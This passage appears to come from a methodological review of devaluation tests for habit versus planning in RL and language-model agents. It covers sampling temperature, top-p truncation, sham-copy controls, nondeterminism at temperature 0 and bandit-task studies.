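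Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, describe how control shifts from goals to habits in such a model. The goal-directed system chooses an action because it is rewarded, and each repetition strengthens the habit. In their simulation, one action was rewarded half the time and the other never was, and the two swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon came to prefer the newly rewarded action. The habit system still favoured the old action long after the swap, until the agent had been choosing the new one more consistently.

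Miller and colleagues assign both planned and cached values to the goal-directed system, because both depend on reward. On that view, w describes the balance between the two within goal-directed control, and residual responding can come from a habit that neither kind of value captures.

Ignoring repetition can also give the wrong estimate of w. Suppose a pure planner has β = 2 and a habit that adds 1 to its log-odds of pressing, much as a reference policy would. It presses 94% of the time before devaluation and 69% afterwards. The earlier formula would estimate its planning weight, w, at 0.64 and attribute the rest to cached values, although the planner has no cached values.

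Many fitted models include a bonus for repeating an action, but fitting could confuse this bonus with β, since both can make choices more consistent. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* checked for this and recovered both parameters well. The bonus in Shahar and colleagues' model applies only to the previous choice, so it could miss a habit that builds up over hundreds of trials.

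Exploration also affects habits of this kind, because random actions count as repetitions. An agent that presses 86% of the time in training ends up with a habit strength of about 0.86 for pressing and 0.14 for waiting, whereas one that always presses approaches 1 and 0. More exploration in training therefore produces a weaker habit. If habit strengths keep updating during the test, random presses help maintain the habit.

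### Habits that give an action a head start

Sequential-sampling models replace the softmax rule with a process that takes time. In the version that Shahar's team fitted to reaction times, a running total moves randomly between two boundaries, one for each action, while the difference in value between the actions pulls it towards the higher-valued one. The agent takes the action whose boundary the total reaches first.

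If the total starts midway between the boundaries, this process gives the same choice probabilities as softmax. β then corresponds to the distance between the boundaries multiplied by how strongly a given value gap pulls the total. A low β can therefore mean that the agent decides hastily or that values influence it only weakly. Choices alone can't separate these explanations, but reaction times can.

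Zhang and colleagues represent habit as a starting point closer to the practised action. Such a starting point could distort a softmax fit. Suppose a pure planner in the two-boundary model has the equivalent of β = 2 and starts 80% of the way towards pressing. By calculation, it presses 97% of the time before devaluation and 77% afterwards. The formula for w would give 0.59, again suggesting cached values that the agent doesn't have.

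In Zhang's own model, habit and noise together produce residual responding. After devaluation, the simulated agents stopped considering food and often considered goals that neither action could satisfy. Their uncertainty about those goals added random amounts to each action's total. After long training, the total for pressing started so close to the threshold that these random amounts could push it over.

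When Zhang and colleagues made the agents forget old experience very slowly, the agents were less uncertain, and the random amounts were too small to trigger pressing even after long training. When the agents forgot quickly, they kept pressing after both short and long training. If this model is right, there may be no clear way to divide the pressing between noise and habit, because the same press can require both.

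The model also predicts slower decisions after devaluation, even in agents with strong habits, so slower responding is not evidence that a habit is absent.

### Controls with copied agents

Artificial agents allow controls that are impossible with animals. The first is a sham-devalued copy. The experimenter makes two copies of the trained agent and puts both through a devaluation phase with the same number of steps and similar messages, but the outcome keeps its value for the sham-devalued copy. Both copies then take the same test.

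The sham copy shows how the test conditions affect pressing when the outcome keeps its value. If β falls from 4 to 1 in a cached agent, both copies press 71% of the time, so comparing them removes the apparent 26-point effect. With the same fall in β, a planning agent's sham copy would press 71% of the time and its devalued copy 47.5%.

If the sham copy's log-odds are used as the "before" value in the formula for w, β also no longer has to stay constant between training and test. The formula then gives the correct weights of 0 for the cached agent and 1 for the planner. The two copies must still have the same β, so the messages they receive should be equally familiar. The coin experiments instead separated these influences by giving people four trials without feedback before announcing the devaluation.

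Reference agents are the second control. The experimenter builds a planning agent and a cached agent for the same task and tests them under the same selection rule as the agent of interest. If that rule is softmax with τ = 0.5, the planner presses 45% of the time after devaluation and the cached agent 86%. An agent that presses 73% of the time appears to be 31% of the way from the cached agent to the planner on the probability scale, but it is 40% of the way on the log-odds scale, which matches its planning weight.

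Giving agents the same temperature doesn't guarantee the same amount of noise, especially if their logits are preferences and not values. The experimenter can instead adjust the reference agents until they press as often as the test agent before devaluation. Akam and colleagues did something similar by matching their other agents to the behaviour of a planner. They then fitted every type of agent to data from every type, and the type that produced each set of data explained it best. An analysis that fails this check shouldn't be trusted to classify an unknown agent.

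The third control is a sweep, in which the experimenter repeats the test at several values of τ or ε with the weights frozen. As τ falls, a planner's residual pressing disappears, because waiting has the higher value. Pressing that reflects a real preference rises towards 100%. These are the calculated press rates for five possible explanations:

| Explanation | Before | Sham copy at test | Devalued copy at test | Devalued copy, τ cut to a tenth |
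|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, noisy choice | 86% | 86% | 45% | 12% |
| 40% planning | 86% | 86% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Cached | 86% | 86% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Cached, noisier at test | 97% | 71% | 71% | over 99.9% |
| Planning with a repetition habit | 94% | 94% | 69% | over 99.9% |

The last row applies when the habit is part of the logits, so that lowering the temperature τ strengthens it too. If the program adds the habit after applying the temperature, pressing falls towards zero as τ falls.

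An experimenter can't distinguish the noisy planner with β = 2 from the less noisy agent with β = 10 and w = 0.92 by varying the temperature of the devalued copy alone. Cutting the temperature to a tenth changes the log-odds from −0.2 to −2 in both, so both then press 12% of the time. The experimenter also needs the sham copies, whose log-odds at the original temperature are 1.8 for the planner and 9 for the other agent.

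With epsilon-greedy selection, the press rate changes linearly with ε, provided the agent faces the same states each time. Extending the line to ε = 0 gives the share of states in which pressing still has the highest value. If the agent replans to allow for its own random actions, its values may change as ε varies, so the experimenter should hold them fixed.

Even with the sham copy and the sweep, partial planning is hard to distinguish from planning with a repetition habit. To separate them, the experimenter can train the agent on two levers that produce the same outcome, forcing it to press one 900 times and the other 100 times. In an agent that learns action values with a learning rate of 0.1, both levers reach a stored value of almost 0.9. After devaluation, a partly cached agent should therefore press the two equally often, whereas an agent with a repetition habit should press the more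 practised lever more.

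## Language-model agents: sampling settings and reasoning before action

A language model also chooses with a softmax, but over tokens rather than whole actions. When it acts as an agent, pressing the lever may mean writing a tool call, a command that another program carries out, after hundreds of tokens of reasoning. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with reinforcement learning on simple choice tasks. The reward arrived only at the last token of each reply, because the environment responds to the action and not to the words before it.

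### Temperature and truncation

The decoding temperature τ divides the token logits before the softmax. At τ = 1 the model samples from the probabilities it learned in training, and at τ = 0 it always takes the most likely token. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that this sampling rule is mathematically the same as the logit model in economics. In that model, a person picks the option with the highest sum of utility and random error, and τ sets the size of the error. But after reinforcement learning, the logits are preferences like those of a PPO policy, so multiplying them by τ doesn't give values in units of reward.

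Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose an agent answers with a single token, "press" or "wait", and the program applies the temperature before truncating. These are the calculated press rates:

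| Trained probability of "press" | τ = 1, top-p 0.95 | τ = 0.7, top-p 0.95 | τ = 1, top-p 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 43% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a choice between two tokens at τ = 0.7 and top-p 0.95, the agent never presses if its trained probability of pressing is below about 11%, so even a million choices wouldn't reveal that this probability was above zero. With top-p 0.5, the choice is always greedy, because the more likely token has at least half the probability.

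Truncation can also hide a devaluation effect when the action is very likely. If devaluation lowers the trained probability of "press" from 99% to 96%, an agent with top-p 0.95 presses every time, both before and after devaluation. An experimenter who wants to measure rare actions should set τ and top-p to 1 and switch top-k off. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, did this in some conditions with three open-weight models.

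### The action probability as an average over reasoning

If the model reasons first, the probability of the final action token depends on the reasoning text that precedes it. The probability of the action is an average over all the texts the model might have written:

P(press) = Σ P(text) × P(press | text)

Suppose an agent presses with probability 0.99 after 60% of its reasoning texts and with probability 0.01 after the other 40%. Its overall press rate is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, even though its choice is nearly certain after each text.

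Taking only one reading before devaluation and one after can mislead an experimenter. Even if the policy hasn't changed, the reading falls from 0.99 to 0.01 in 24% of such tests, which looks like complete sensitivity to devaluation, and rises from 0.01 to 0.99 in another 24%. The experimenter has to average the probabilities over many runs, because averaging the log-odds gives the wrong press rate, 71% in this example.

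Reusing an old reasoning text is a subtler mistake that can hide the effect of devaluation. Devaluation might lower the share of reasoning texts that favour pressing from 60% to 20%, which would lower the press rate to about 21%. But if the experimenter pasted in a text from before devaluation and measured the probability of pressing at the final token, it could be 0.99 both before and after devaluation.

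In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes. The probability of the action token approached 1 after the model had reasoned, so they estimated the policy from how often the model took each action. They ran ten trajectories per grid at a temperature of τ = 0.7. Even in a square that all ten trajectories crossed once, an estimate near 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

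Using the final token's probability from each run is hardly more precise than counting actions. In the 60/40 example, 100 runs give a standard error of 4.8 percentage points with the probabilities and 4.9 with the counts, because nearly all the variation between runs comes from the reasoning.

It is therefore essential to repeat runs, as Schulz and Scheuber recommend, and to report the number of runs and the temperature. They also want researchers to measure the variation between runs before judging a difference, and their own replication shows why. An earlier study had found that a vacuum-cleaner manual, meant as a neutral text, lowered a language model's score on an anxiety questionnaire. Schulz and Scheuber didn't see this drop when they repeated the experiment, but they used other models, which could also explain the difference.

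Repeated runs can also locate the point where the reasoning settles the action. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines a probability distribution over final answers after each step of a reasoning text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, estimate such distributions by keeping the text up to a chosen sentence and generating the rest 100 times. In one experiment, they took reasoning influenced by a misleading hint and put its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint. The share of runs that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they included more sentences. If reasoning about a lever builds up in the same way, no single sentence will mark the decision to press.

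Macar and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B 100 times on each of a set of job applications and picked out eight prompts on which its decisions varied. On these prompts, it answered yes in 46% of runs on average. Because they selected for variability, the result shows that mixed decisions occur but not how common they are.

### How temperature can reverse a preference

With a softmax over two actions, no temperature can make the lower-valued action more likely than the higher-valued one. This is no longer guaranteed when a language model reasons before acting, because the temperature applies to each token and several reasoning texts can lead to the same action.

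Suppose a model can open its reasoning in four ways. One opening has a probability of 40% and leads to waiting, and the other three have probabilities of 20% each and lead to pressing. At τ = 1 the agent presses 60% of the time, and at τ = 0.5 it presses about 43% of the time. At τ = 0 it always takes the most likely opening and never presses. If an experimenter tested this agent at τ = 1 before devaluation and at τ = 0 afterwards, the agent would switch from mostly pressing to never pressing with no change in its weights or its information about the outcome.

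A reversal in a language-model agent's choices is strong evidence of changed preferences only if the decoding settings stayed the same. Greedy decoding can't show which action the agent would take most often, because it follows the most likely token at each step and may arrive at an action the agent doesn't take in most sampled runs.

### Variation between runs at temperature 0

A model at τ = 0 often gives different replies to the same prompt, although in principle it should give the same reply every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at τ = 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

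The main cause is other traffic on the server. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum and slightly different logits. If two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one ranks first. All 1,000 replies were identical when He used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. In a separate speed test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds after some optimisation, compared with 26 for the standard software.

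*The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the same explanation and says the more common one, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, is incomplete. There are also causes outside the arithmetic. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), providers may replace a model with a new version without notice and keep the same name.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the token probabilities of four models varied when other prompts shared the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. The softmax explains most of this pattern. A small change in log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times that change, so the same rounding error moves a probability of 0.5 about 25 times as far as one of 0.99.

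Rounding errors should matter most after devaluation, because pressing and waiting are then almost equally likely. In an agent that reasons first, the final token is usually close to certain, so the errors have more effect earlier, at points where the reasoning could continue in more than one way.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at τ = 0, gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. These figures count differences in text. Actions probably vary less, because two differently worded replies can contain the same action.

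Repeated runs at τ = 0 can't replace sampling, because they show how sensitive the most likely reply is to rounding, not how often the agent would press under its trained policy. If an experimenter ran all the baseline prompts at a quiet hour and all the devalued ones at a busy hour, the difference in server load could contribute to the measured effect. Interleaving the two conditions in random order protects against this and against an unannounced change of model during the experiment.

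### What current interfaces reveal

An experimenter who runs an open-weight model can set every sampling option and read every token probability, but commercial interfaces offer less. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing models, found in April 2026 that token probabilities were available for Google's Gemini models from version 2.0 onward, for OpenAI's models, and for some open models through the hosting services Fireworks and Together. They were not available for most other models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers.

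Interfaces that return token probabilities may list only a few. The one used in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) returned only the five most likely tokens. The study marked a distribution as partly observed if the valid answers among those five added up to less than 0.90, and it didn't fill in the missing values. An action missing from the list can still have a probability of up to 0.03 if the five listed tokens add up to 0.97. When an answer took more than one token, the study multiplied the token probabilities, so the probability of "23" was the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" after "2". The probability of a tool call with several parts has to be calculated the same way.

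Temperature isn't always adjustable either. In November 2026, Foster tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, setting the temperature to 1 wherever the interface allowed it. The providers returned summaries of the models' reasoning, not the full text, and didn't disclose all the sampling settings. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that default temperatures aren't standardised across providers and that consumer chat products don't show the setting. Two models tested "at the default" may therefore differ in randomness for reasons unrelated to habit.

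The choice of temperature can matter more for one model than for another. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated its experiment at a temperature of τ = 0 with the models that supported this setting. Most findings held, but the model Centaur became much more repetitive, and its learning scores split into two clusters.

### Stated probabilities and actual choices

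When token probabilities are unavailable, researchers could ask the model how likely it is to press, but its answer may not be a reliable substitute. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes conflicting conclusions from studies that compare stated confidence with token probabilities and with agreement among sampled answers. It finds that the ranking of these measures can depend on how the comparison is measured, even for identical answers. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that token probabilities are a poor guide to the probability of events in the world, and prefer probabilities the model states explicitly.

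Both works are about how well a number reflects the truth of an answer or the chance of an event. A devaluation test measures how often the agent presses over repeated runs, and a stated probability is at best a prediction of that frequency.

Foster's results give some reason to doubt a model's predictions of its own choices. Foster told six models to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, Haiku, Gemini, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 always chose the letter with the higher probability, even when told to choose it two-thirds of the time. Following such an instruction isn't the same as predicting one's own choices, but a model that predicts it will choose a letter two-thirds of the time may still choose it every time.

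When Foster gave the models a tool that returned random numbers, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. The decoding settings don't control this source of randomness, so an agent that can call a random-number tool or run code can act at random even at τ = 0.

The same experiments show how an average can look like random choice. Foster also had the models play a game in which two players each choose between two actions. When the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action, Gemma 4, reasoning before it answered, chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies. Each action was listed first in half of the prompts, so the pooled rate was exactly 50%, even though the choices weren't random. Listing order mattered mainly when the model was indifferent, and devaluation leaves an agent close to indifferent between pressing and waiting. If every prompt lists "press" first,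 such an agent could press every time and appear to have a strong habit. Experimenters should vary the order and report a rate for each version of the prompt.

Running each choice in a separate conversation is just as important. When Foster's models could see their earlier choices and had to pick each letter half the time, five of the six switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent choices would produce about 12 such sequences. Standard errors that assume independent choices would therefore be wrong for a test run in a single conversation.

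### Random choice in bandit tasks

In a bandit task, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payout rates and learns from the results. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 a choice between two planets where they might find gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds per condition and answered with a single token.

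When both planets paid out 25% of the time, the models' choices split fairly evenly overall but very unevenly within games. At τ = 0, one planet received at least 80% of the choices in 90% to 97% of games. In a devaluation test, an average press rate of 50% could likewise mean that the agent always presses in half of the runs and never presses in the other half.

Wang and colleagues fitted a softmax learning model and found an inverse temperature β close to 5 in nearly every condition. They had capped β at 5, so the estimates show only that it was high. Their model also had no term for repeating earlier choices, and a tendency to repeat can be mistaken for a high β.

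They conclude that the pattern is robust to temperature and top-p, but two of their four settings used a top-p of 0.5. A top-p of 0.5 makes a choice between two tokens greedy at any temperature, as the table of press rates shows, unless other tokens take up much of the probability. Those two settings were therefore bound to give similar results. The settings with top-p 1 provide better evidence. Even at τ = 2, DeepSeek switched planets after only about 15% of losses in the equal-payout game.

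Gemini's choices did change at τ = 2. With payout rates of 75% and 25%, it chose the better planet 65% of the time, compared with 98% at τ = 0, and its average winnings fell from 74 to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid replies, which counted as losses. But only about 2% of replies were invalid, which could account for at most two lost wins in 100 rounds. Choosing the worse planet more often would reduce wins by about 16, so it explains much more of the fall.

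The way an experimenter handles invalid replies can add noise. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had their program take a random action when a reply contained no valid one. The share of invalid replies then works like ε. If 6% of replies are invalid and there are two actions, the program presses on 3% of trials, though the agent chose nothing. Reporting invalid replies as a separate category avoids this.

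Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma2 models of three sizes on tasks with ten options. Over 50 steps, the smallest model tried 40% of the options and the two larger ones tried 65%. When they didn't reason first, all three tried only about 25%. The record of past choices in the prompt also affected how random the next choice was. As one action appeared more often in that record, the smallest model repeated it more consistently, while the largest repeated it less consistently. An experimenter who puts the training history in the prompt could therefore change an agent's randomness by making the training longer.

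Findings seem to conflict on how reinforcement learning affects exploration in these tasks. Schmied and colleagues found that it made the smallest Gemma2 model try 12% more of the options after 30,000 updates, following an initial fall. Chen and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model became greedier. It chose the option with the best results so far on 48.7% of the first 50 steps before training, and on 78% to 85% afterward, depending on the reward.

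The two results are compatible, because an agent can try every option once and then stick to the best. The models also behaved differently before training, when Gemma2 explored too little and Qwen chose the leading option less than half the time. Chen and colleagues warn that trained agents sometimes abandoned the best option for good, but the evidence is weak. By step 50, this had happened in none of 64 games before training and in one to five of 64 afterwards.

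The increase in greedy choice matters more for a devaluation test because it can distort a comparison of brief and long training, just as a falling ε does. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) finds that training itself concentrates the token probabilities, so a briefly trained copy and a fully trained one differ in randomness even at the same decoding temperature. The experimenter has to measure each copy's randomness over repeated runs, with a sham-devalued copy at each training length for comparison.
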